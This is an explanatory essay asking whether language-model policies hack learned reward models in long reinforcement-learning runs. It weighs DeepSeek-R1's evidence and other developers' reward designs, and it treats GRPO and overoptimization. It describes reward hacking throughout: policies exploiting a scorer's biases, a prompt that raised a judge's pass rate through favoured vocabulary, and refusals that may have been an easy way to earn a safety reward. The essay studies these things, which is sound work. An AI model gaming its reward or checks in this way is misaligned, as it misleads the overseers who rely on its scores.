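# Do learned reward models get hacked in long reinforcement learning runs? The evidence behind developers' claims

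## What is a neural reward model, and what would show that it was hacked?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. This is a central method for building reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering.

The scorer can be a fixed program, such as one that compares a final number with an answer key, or a second neural network that has learned from examples which answers are good. The second network is called a neural (or learned) reward model, and several developers say they don't use one in their long training runs on reasoning tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek said one reason was that the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's flaws. Claims like this need careful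 checking because people use "hacking" for several different results, some of which can occur even when the model hasn't exploited the scorer.

### How scores change the model

The language model in training is called the policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the usual objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

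The first term is the average reward that the policy $\pi_\theta$ earns. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

DeepSeek's algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers (16 in DeepSeek's run), collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each answer an advantage:

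$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each update pushes an answer's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one answer's probability.

Suppose the policy gives four answers to a mathematics question and only the first is right. The rewards below are made up. One set comes from a program that checks the final number, and the other comes from a learned reward model that scores long, tidy working too highly.

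| Answer | Program's reward | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, two lines long | 1 | +1.73 | 0.7 | +0.63 |
| B: wrong, long and neatly set out | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +1.26 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.63 |
| D: wrong, breaks off halfway | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.26 |

The program's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the update makes answer A more likely and the other three less likely. The learned scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and the update they produce favours B most, even though B is wrong. One such update does little harm, but thousands that all favour the same feature could teach the policy to write like B.

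The division by the standard deviation matters more than it may seem to. If the learned scores were 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, the top answer would still get an advantage of +1.41. A difference that is pure noise can therefore move the policy as hard as a real one. (If all four scores tie, the group teaches the policy nothing.)

Developers can use GRPO with either kind of scorer. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the algorithm as getting its rewards from a reward model.

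### The kinds of reward

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program. DeepSeek's examples are a checker that compares the boxed final answer with the known one, and a compiler that runs submitted code against test cases.

A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, such as two summaries of an article, where a reader has marked one as better. An outcome reward model also scores a finished answer as a whole, but its training labels record whether the answer was correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces outcome reward models to a 2021 paper that trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. He also warns that the literature uses the term loosely. For example, Liu and colleagues classify preference models as outcome models because both score complete responses.

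A process reward model scores each intermediate step of a solution. In the common scheme that Lambert describes, a step gets 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is wrong, so a solution that drops a minus sign in its third line should lose marks there. Other process models estimate the chance that the working so far will end in the right answer, so they would give a wrong step a high score if it was likely to lead to the right answer anyway.

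The last kind is the model-based verifier, a language model that judges whether the policy's answer agrees with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "fifty per cent", a strict text match gives zero, but a verifier can give full marks. The verifier is a neural network, but unlike a preference model, it is given the right answer.

Each of these scores stands in for something else. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, among rule-based rewards, mathematics checkers usually ignore the working and sometimes misread the answer, and unit tests never cover everything a program should do. Whichever kind of score is used, the one that training pushes up is called the proxy reward, and an independent measure of what it should track is called the gold reward.

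### Why a learned score is good only near its data

Preference reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, it sets the probability of the observed choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

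$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the model assigns that choice a probability of 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a thousand to every score for a given prompt would not change it.

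That arbitrary zero doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. But GRPO has no such protection against a second weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the reward model's scores are extrapolations away from the labelled data. The loss constrains the scores of responses in the training pairs, but the score of a response unlike any of them depends on whatever pattern the network learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, including at lengths where no annotator would agree.

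Reinforcement learning can lead a reward model to score answers unlike its training data, because each update shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A reward model that only ranked ordinary answers might never face this problem. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the policy as moving ever further from the reward model's data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues find in their survey that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that leading defences against reward hacking also struggle on data unlike the reward model's training set.

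Hacking depends on where the scorer is wrong as well as on how far the policy moves. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a scorer can have a large error close to the starting policy, and training can exploit it by raising the probability of answers that the model already gave occasionally. Moving far from the starting policy can also be harmless if the scorer stays accurate in that direction.

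Shang and colleagues prove something that bears directly on long runs. Take a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of answers that the proxy scores wrongly, and suppose the proxy is right about everything else. Training on the proxy and training on the gold reward then yield policies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each other, up to training time $T$, provided that the starting policy's probability of giving any answer in $\mathcal{Z}$ is at most

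$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error and $B$ bounds the size of the features that describe each answer. So mistakes about very rare answers are harmless for a while. But $T$ sits in the exponent: the longer the run, the rarer the mis-scored answers must have been at the outset for the guarantee to hold. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and it gives a sufficient condition, so a run outside the bound may still go perfectly well.

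### What makes a run long

The simplest measure is the number of policy updates, which *DeepSeek-R1* counts as training steps. This number is easy to report but hard to compare across runs, because the learning rate, batch size and clipping rule all change how far one update moves the policy.

KL distance is meant to measure how far the policy has moved during training. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, which researchers can estimate by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty this distance grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the updates would make it about four times as large. A strong penalty can keep a policy close to its starting point for thousands of updates.

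Gao and colleagues point out that KL distance can rise when a policy changes in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL distance for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL distance of only about 10 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-$n$, both to improve and to go wrong. KL distance also depends on the reference policy. DeepSeek's run replaced its reference policy every 400 updates, so its penalty restrained drift since the last replacement but put no fixed limit on the distance from the start.

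The third measure is the rise in proxy reward, which is what training optimizes. The two methods that Gao and colleagues compared looked much more alike on this measure. But reward models score on different scales, so Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale their scores before comparing them. A right-or-wrong reward also has a maximum. Once the policy answers nearly every training question correctly, the proxy reward can barely rise, though the updates continue and the KL distance may keep growing.

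A run can therefore have many updates, a moderate KL divergence and only a small gain in proxy reward. A developer's statement that hacking appears "in long runs" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these three measures grew.

### Four results that get called hacking

Reward hacking, strictly, means gaining reward through flaws in the reward instead of by doing the task better. Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy reward as hackable if there is some pair of policies where it scores the truly worse one higher. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this leaves open whether the policy that training produces is any good. Nearly every useful proxy is likely to be hackable in Skalse's sense, so evidence of hacking has to come from training runs.

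The weakest evidence of hacking is a growing gap between proxy and gold reward. Wahi observes that the gap depends on the units, and that a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant ranks every answer perfectly despite the gap. Some papers treat the gap as the problem itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a proxy reward far above the true one, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization in terms of a gap that grows with optimization.

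Gao and colleagues have a subtler case. Let the proxy be the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. As selection pushes the proxy up, the expected gold reward rises by a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the proxy's gain. With equal variances that is half a point of gold for each point of proxy. The gap widens for as long as selection continues, and the policy gets better the whole time.

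Shang and colleagues show that the gold reward can stop rising even when a policy trains on the gold reward itself. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage (here the reward minus the average, with no division). If the average reward is 0.3, a mediocre answer with reward 0.5 and probability 30% gets a push of 0.06, while a perfect answer with reward 1 and probability 1% gets 0.007. Probability shifts to the mediocre answer, and they prove that the policy can stay stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. A plateau can also hide an exploit. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

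Overoptimization occurs when the gold reward actually falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Wahi's condition for it is that the average proxy reward goes up and the average gold reward goes down between two successive points in training. Gao and colleagues set out to fit curves to this pattern, which is the one that would give a developer good reason to stop using a reward.

A loss on some other task does not by itself show that the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, measured as the share of words in the target language. In an ablation (a comparison of runs that differ in one component), this reward slightly lowered performance. But the policy did what the reward measured, and DeepSeek wanted that behavior because it made the text more readable.

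### Four checks on a run

A policy that hacks a reward model gains proxy reward, so showing that hacking occurred first requires showing that the proxy reward rose. If the proxy and gold rewards both fall, the more likely explanation is broken training, such as a learning rate that is too high.

Next, an independent measure of the same goal must fall. A gap between that measure and the learned reward is not enough, nor is a plateau. The measure must track the same goal because a policy trained to solve mathematics problems has not hacked its reward just because it gets worse at writing poetry. Wahi asks that a study state what its independent measure actually measures, since no measure is perfectly reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the independent measure, called the gold reward, was itself a learned reward model. This makes the comparison clean but leaves open how far human judges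 would agree with it.

Performance should not fall in a control run that uses another reward. Pan and colleagues warn that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the training data and how the model samples its answers, any of which could lower performance. A good control starts from the same model, uses the same training questions and algorithm, and changes only the reward. If its performance also falls, the learned reward is not the obvious cause. The two runs should also be comparable in length on more than one measure, because after the same number of updates one policy may have moved much further from the starting model than the other.

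Even then, the learned reward might have done worse only because its scores were noisy. Evidence of hacking therefore requires finding an exploit in the outputs, meaning a feature that becomes more common during training, earns reward, and does not help with the task. Reading samples can suggest such a feature. A stronger test is to remove it from a set of answers, change nothing else, and see whether the reward model's scores drop.

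A run can miss one of these demanding conditions and still contain hacking. The vocabulary trick in Wahi's example raised the proxy and is visible in the text, but the defect measure never fell, so it would fail the second check. It is still reward hacking by the plain definition, but it provides no evidence of the harm claimed by developers who avoid learned rewards.

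## What did DeepSeek claim, and what did it publish in support?

In the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that it used no outcome or process neural reward model to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero "because we find that the neural reward model may suffer from reward ..." in large-scale training. It also gave a separate reason, that retraining a reward model requires extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The only rewards were rule-based, for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

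The sentence leaves unclear whether DeepSeek had observed hacking. "We find" suggests that it had, but "may suffer" means only that hacking is possible. The January preprint didn't resolve this, because DeepSeek attached no run, plot or citation to the sentence, and the only appendix listed contributors.

### The claim after peer review

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and DeepSeek also revised the preprint. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in general because of "our observation" that they are prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. The claim now has a stated source, which is DeepSeek's own experience. The *Nature* version's long supplement includes a short section on reward hacking, with one plot.

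Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) names one of the referees of DeepSeek's paper, Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face. It reports that DeepSeek responded to the reviews by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions of the model and clarifying technical details, including the training data and safety. The article doesn't list evidence about reward models among the changes, so it is unclear from this account whether a referee requested the plot or DeepSeek volunteered it.

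### The reward model that DeepSeek did use

DeepSeek kept using learned rewards for some of its training. It built R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and then ran reinforcement learning again, this time on both reasoning problems and general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-playing.

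In that last stage, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for the reasoning problems. No program can check whether a short story is good, so for general requests it used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The hacking it reported involved the helpfulness model.

DeepSeek trained this model on 66,000 pairs of responses, all to questions that need no extended reasoning. The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, rather than from human readers. According to the judging instructions in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and correct any mistakes it found. It then had to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek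 had V3 judge each pair four times, which reduces the effect of a single erratic verdict but not of a consistent bias.

DeepSeek made sure that the chosen and rejected responses were of comparable length across the whole dataset, so the reward model couldn't learn a blanket rule that longer is better. It could still learn narrower rules. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of advice and translation requests, the preferred response might usually be 200 words longer for advice and 200 words shorter for translation. The average lengths would match, but the reward model could still learn to favour long-winded advice.

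DeepSeek trained the reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but set no length limit when using it to supply rewards. A very long response would therefore have been longer than anything the model had seen in training.

That gap probably mattered less than it seems, because the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, not the chain of thought before it. The released R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, so an average summary would have to grow roughly twelvefold to reach the training limit. DeepSeek gives no summary lengths for the run in which it saw hacking, so nobody outside the company can tell whether summaries grew that long.

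DeepSeek also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, according to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek's reason was that more steps with these rewards may lead to hacking, and it refers readers to the plot in the supplement.

### What the plot contains

In the plot, the reward trends upwards over about 700 training steps, while pass@1 falls on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and DeepSeek usually estimates it by averaging over several attempts.

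DeepSeek gives no figures for either curve in the text, but the axes limit how large the effect could be. The reward axis runs from 3.00 to 5.00 and the pass@1 axis from 0.28 to 0.36, so if the curve stays inside the axes, pass@1 fell by at most eight percentage points. A fall from 36% to 28% would mean losing more than a fifth of the problems the model had been solving, a serious loss for a model that DeepSeek promoted for its reasoning. A fall half that size would be much less serious.

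| Check | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|
| The proxy reward rises | Yes, over about 700 steps |
| An independent measure of the same goal falls | Unknown: the reward model scores helpfulness, and Codeforces measures programming |
| A control run with another reward does not fall | No control run |
| The outputs show the exploit | No sample outputs |

So the plot passes one check out of four. It contradicts none of the others, but it offers no evidence on them.

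DeepSeek also omits details needed to interpret the run. It doesn't say which model it trained, so it could have been the full-size model or a much smaller one. It gives no KL distance, so the 700 steps could have changed the model a lot or only modestly. It shows one pair of curves and doesn't mention repeating the run with another random seed.

DeepSeek also doesn't report the size of the Codeforces test set, which affects how reliable a drop of a few points is. With 100 problems and one attempt at each, a score near 32% could have a standard error of up to 4.7 points. With sixteen attempts at each, the error would be at most 1.2 points. A decline that continues over many checkpoints is harder to attribute to chance than a gap between two, which counts in DeepSeek's favour.

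The next experiment in the *Nature* supplement, an ablation of the one-language reward, is much better documented. DeepSeek names the policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It trains this model for about 5,000 steps both with and without the reward, and plots both runs' scores for language consistency, mathematics and coding. DeepSeek could have used the same design to test the helpfulness reward.

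A control run would probably have been affordable. DeepSeek says R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, and its plots of that run extend to about 10,000 steps, or around ten GPU hours a step. At that rate, 700 more steps would take 7,000 GPU hours, or $14,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. This is a rough estimate, since the GPU time per step depends on the batch size and the length of the answers. If the policy in the plot was smaller than R1-Zero, the control would have cost less.

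### Could coding have fallen without any hacking?

DeepSeek says that the helpfulness model has systematic biases, that the policy learns to produce responses that suit those biases but that people don't actually prefer, and that this can worsen performance on tasks that need complex reasoning. Each step is plausible. But the plot includes no measure of what people prefer, and the coding score could fall because training on one kind of task can interfere with another.

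The same weights produce the model's chat replies and its programs, so an update that improves one can make the other worse. GRPO makes this more likely because it applies a response's advantage to the entire output. When a summary earns a high helpfulness score, the update also makes the preceding chain of thought more probable, even though the reward model scores only the summary.

If the most readable summaries tend to follow short chains of thought, training on helpfulness would teach the model to think less. The model could then also think less on programming problems, which would hurt its performance. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek found that R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so a model that had learned to stop early would fail mainly on the hard ones.

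The two curves in DeepSeek's plot could look the same even if the reward model scored the helpfulness of every summary perfectly, because the policy could still become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming.

DeepSeek knew about this risk. Its stated reason for scoring only the summary was to minimise interference with the underlying reasoning. Its papers also contain two examples in which a reward lowered a score on some other task and DeepSeek didn't call it hacking:

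- In the language experiment, the policy's mathematics score stayed about the same, while its coding score slipped slightly.
- After training for safety, R1 began refusing some questions on a Chinese factual benchmark, Chinese SimpleQA. It scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it could have scored over 70% without the safety training.

The refusals are harder to interpret than the language reward. The safety reward worked as intended if DeepSeek wanted the model to decline those questions. But if the questions were harmless, the policy may have learned to refuse as an easy way to earn the safety reward, which would be a textbook exploit. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the refusals to tell which happened. Someone would likewise have to read the model's outputs to tell whether the Codeforces curve reflects an exploit.

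In R1's second stage, programs scored the coding answers and the helpfulness model scored only general requests. If the plotted run divided rewards the same way, the policy could not have earned helpfulness reward by writing worse code. The drop on Codeforces would then be a side effect, and it would not show whether the policy was exploiting the helpfulness model on general requests or answering them well.

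Measuring helpfulness at several points in the same run would distinguish between these explanations. Blind comparisons by human readers would be best, but DeepSeek could also have used two cheaper tests that it ran on the finished R1, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0 (another chat benchmark), with GPT-4 as the judge. If it had run them on checkpoints from steps 0, 400 and 700, a fall in the scores would have been decent evidence that the policy was exploiting flaws in its reward model. A rise would have been weaker evidence of the opposite, because GPT-4 may share some of the preferences that V3 passed on to the reward model.

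DeepSeek's comparison of the released R1 with the checkpoint from just before the second reinforcement learning stage gives some indirect evidence. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on medium problems and from 33.2% to 34.4% on hard ones. So the model was no worse at coding after the stage than before it, even though the last 400 steps included preference reward. That fits DeepSeek's view that a short exposure is safe. It would also fit if 1,300 steps of rule-based training had raised the scores by more than this and the last 400 steps had reversed part of the gain. A score from step 1,300 would distinguish the two explanations.

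### From a helpfulness score to a reasoning score

Even conclusive evidence that the policy hacked the helpfulness model would not establish DeepSeek's claim about R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek had to choose whether to use a learned model to reward answers to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Such a model would be trained on solutions to those problems, labelled by whether the answer or the step was correct. The helpfulness model was trained on no such solutions, and its labels record which of two replies V3 chose as better, so the two models would make different mistakes. For instance, a correctness model might reward a confident proof that contains a false lemma, and a plot about helpfulness doesn't show how often a policy would find such proofs.

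The plotted run may also have come too late to explain why DeepSeek left reward models out of R1-Zero. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate some of the worked examples for R1's first stage, so R1-Zero must have existed before R1's second reinforcement learning stage. If the plotted run belongs to that second stage, it took place after DeepSeek had made the decision. DeepSeek may well have seen hacking in earlier work, but if so, it has not published the observation behind its decision.

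DeepSeek comes closer to the subject in a list of approaches that failed during R1's development, where it describes three problems with process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labelling may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And once a developer introduces such a model, DeepSeek writes, "it inevitably leads to reward hacking".

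This is DeepSeek's strongest wording on the subject, and it has the least evidence behind it. DeepSeek cites Gao and colleagues' 2022 overoptimization paper and no experiment of its own. Gao and colleagues trained policies against preference reward models that scored complete responses, so their results apply to process reward models only by analogy. One set of experiments also could not come close to establishing the word "inevitably", because a single long run in which a process reward model held up would refute the claim.

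DeepSeek evidently did try process reward models, because it ends the entry by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks "in our experiments". It found them good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small for the extra computation. That finding is first-hand, but DeepSeek gives no numbers for it, and it concerns computation, not hacking. DeepSeek also introduces the list with a caution that its failures don't mean these approaches can't produce good reasoning models. That caution is hard to reconcile with the claim that process reward models "inevitably" lead to hacking.

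The wording is the same in the January preprint and the *Nature* supplement. DeepSeek added a plot for the helpfulness model during peer review, but the process-reward passage still relies on the same citation.

### How much weight the observation deserves

DeepSeek's claim is better supported than it would seem from four checks on one plot. The researchers who reported hacking had run the training themselves and could read as many of the policy's responses as they liked. They say they saw the policy exploit the reward, and they had little reason to invent this, since it reflects poorly on a reward model they had built for their flagship model and were still using.

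DeepSeek also acted on this claim. It limited preference rewards to less than a quarter of the second stage's steps, even though they were the part of that stage aimed directly at making R1 pleasant to talk to. If DeepSeek had thought the problem was hypothetical, it would have had an incentive to use them for longer. The restriction is also more credible because it is narrow. DeepSeek kept learned rewards for general requests and, in the *Nature* supplement, endorses language models as judges when they are given the correct answer, so it has no general objection to neural networks as scorers.

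The long run without a learned reward also went well. Over about 10,000 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level and from about 78% to 95% on the level below. The run was more than ten times as long as the one in the reward-hacking plot. It isn't a control for that run, because the training questions and the test were different, and the model may have been too. But its results would have been a good reason for DeepSeek to keep training without a learned reward.

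An ambiguous warning from one run was reason enough for DeepSeek to leave out the learned reward, because in mathematics it could compare the model's answer with a known one, which takes little compute and no second network. Other developers cite DeepSeek for the general claim that policies hack neural reward models in long reasoning runs, which needs stronger evidence than DeepSeek's decision did.

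DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine, but a general assistant still had to be trained on conversation, writing and other open-ended work. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* lists reward hacking among the limitations of its method, because tasks like writing have no dependable rule-based reward and a policy can find shortcuts to a high score from a learned one. For R1, DeepSeek relied on supervised fine-tuning for these tasks and stopped the preference training after 400 steps.

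## What reasons do other developers give, and how many report their own data?

If policies regularly hack learned reward models in long runs, developers other than DeepSeek should have seen it too. DeepSeek described its rewards a month before R1, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and twice afterwards, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Alibaba described its own in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and Zhipu AI did so in *GLM-5* (2026). NVIDIA has published *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of a family of models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on the smallest of them, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

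None of these eight reports supports its choice of reward with a run in which a policy hacked a learned reward model. Most of the reasons they give are stated without evidence.

### Judges that write before they score

Several of these developers have moved from scalar reward models to generative ones. A scalar reward model reads a response and outputs a number. A generative reward model, or generative judge, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its scores.

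NVIDIA built the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate replies, and writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

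$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{1} - G_{1}| - |P_{2} - G_{2}| - |P_{r} - G_{r}|$$

where $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_r$ are the judge's two scores and its ranking, $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_r$ are the labels, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judge breaks the required format. Suppose the labels are 5, 3 and 2. A judge that answers 4, 3 and 2 loses one point, and a judge that breaks the format loses ten. The written assessment earns nothing by itself, so a judge can get full reward for the right numbers and the wrong reasons.

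The policy still trains on numerical rewards. NVIDIA samples 16 replies to each prompt, has the judge compare each reply with its neighbours, and averages the resulting scores. GRPO then turns those averages into advantages, as it would any other reward.

| Report | Rewards, by stage | Reason for the choice | What the reason rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Rules where possible; a learned model for free-form answers and creative writing | Rules resist manipulation; preference data with written reasoning reduces hacking | Assertion |
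| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Verifiers for reasoning; then rules, a judge with a reference answer and a scalar preference model for general tasks | Well-designed rules prevent hacking; the preference model covers more requests | Assertion |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | One merged stage: rules for reasoning and agent tasks, a generative judge with a rubric per prompt for general tasks | None | Nothing |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | All tasks together instead of in separate stages | Training on everything at once is less prone to hacking | Unreported observation |
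| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Mostly programs, with some judges; then a generative judge for preferences; then the programs again | Generative judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, which reduces hacking | Citations, plus its own data on the judge's accuracy |
| *GLM-5* | Judge models and other checkers for reasoning; then rules, outcome reward models and generative judges for general tasks | Outcome reward models are easier to hack; generative judges are more robust but noisier | Assertion |
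| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | NVIDIA's generative judge for preferences | Comparing all pairs of replies gives a better signal | Citation of the Nano recipe |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules or tests for easily checked tasks; the policy itself as generative judge for the rest | Scalar models need extensive human annotation; the new judge scores robustly | Assertion |

Other developers have addressed narrower parts of the question. For example, the Tülu 3, Qwen2.5-Math and Kimi k1.5 papers cover mathematics, Seed1.5-Thinking covers judges that see a reference answer, MiniMax-M1 covers length, and Kimi K2 covers retraining.

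### Where the reasons come from

Alibaba writes in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that well-designed rules can assess correctness with high precision, "preventing issues like reward hacking". It gives no data or citation for this. The words "well-designed" also make the claim hard to test, because anyone can call a rule badly designed once a policy has exploited it.

DeepSeek had made much the same claim in December 2024, when it called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It therefore already preferred such rewards before R1, which makes it harder to tell whether its decision about R1-Zero came from newly observing hacking or from a general view about which rewards are reliable.

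None of the eight reports cites DeepSeek's R1 paper or Gao and colleagues' overoptimization study as evidence of hacking when explaining the choice of rewards. NVIDIA does cite the R1 paper on other points, such as that a model spends more computation on thinking when this earns more reward.

Surveys repeat the claim, but the works they cite provide little evidence for it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes reward models as "often prone to reward hacking" and says this has prompted researchers to favour rules. It cites works from 2016, 2017 and 2024. The two older works can't have tested a reasoning language model in a long run, because none existed then.

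*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, offers the simpler explanation that rule-based rewards became prominent because R1 succeeded. A developer who saw a rival get excellent results with an answer checker had good reason to use one too, whether or not learned rewards fail. The popularity of rules for mathematics and code is therefore weak evidence that learned rewards get hacked.

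### Nobody has given up learned rewards

All four developers still use learned rewards for open-ended tasks. Alibaba trained a scalar preference model for Qwen3 because it needs no reference answer and makes Qwen3 more engaging and helpful. Zhipu AI uses "outcome reward models" for general tasks such as writing and role-playing. Some of these tasks have no right answer, so the term probably covers any model that scores a complete response.

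Some developers also use learned judges to score tasks they treat as checkable. For GLM-5's training on mathematics, science and code, Zhipu AI assigned "judge models or evaluation systems" to different sources of questions, each giving a right-or-wrong reward. NVIDIA used a language model to grade answers to questions about long documents, in a training stage named for its verifiable rewards. In practice, the divide is more between tasks with and without a known answer than between programs and neural networks.

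For R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because using them for longer might lead to reward hacking. For the later V3.2, it merged reasoning, agent and general tasks into a single stage and trained for "thousands of steps", with a generative judge scoring the general tasks. If the general tasks were included throughout, the policy trained against a learned reward for much longer than DeepSeek had thought safe for R1.

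*DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't explain the change. The generative judge may be harder to exploit than R1's helpfulness model, or the reasoning tasks may have kept the policy from drifting. V3.2's version of GRPO could also have helped, because it no longer divides by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in a judge's scores no longer produce large updates. DeepSeek doesn't plot the judge's scores against an independent measure of quality, so the run shows only that long training based partly on a learned reward can produce a model good enough to release.

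### Are generative judges harder to exploit?

Zhipu AI says that outcome reward models give consistent scores and train efficiently, but that a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. It says generative judges resist this better, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next. Zhipu combines both with rules so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. This is sensible if those claims are true, but the passage reports no comparison of outcome reward models with generative judges.

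NVIDIA offers more evidence. It cites three works for the claim that generative judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, and shows its own judge improving during training on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (two public tests of judges) and on an internal test set. But these tests use fixed sets of responses, so they don't measure how well the judge scores the unusual responses that a policy may produce after training against it. NVIDIA also doesn't report a run with a scalar reward model for comparison.

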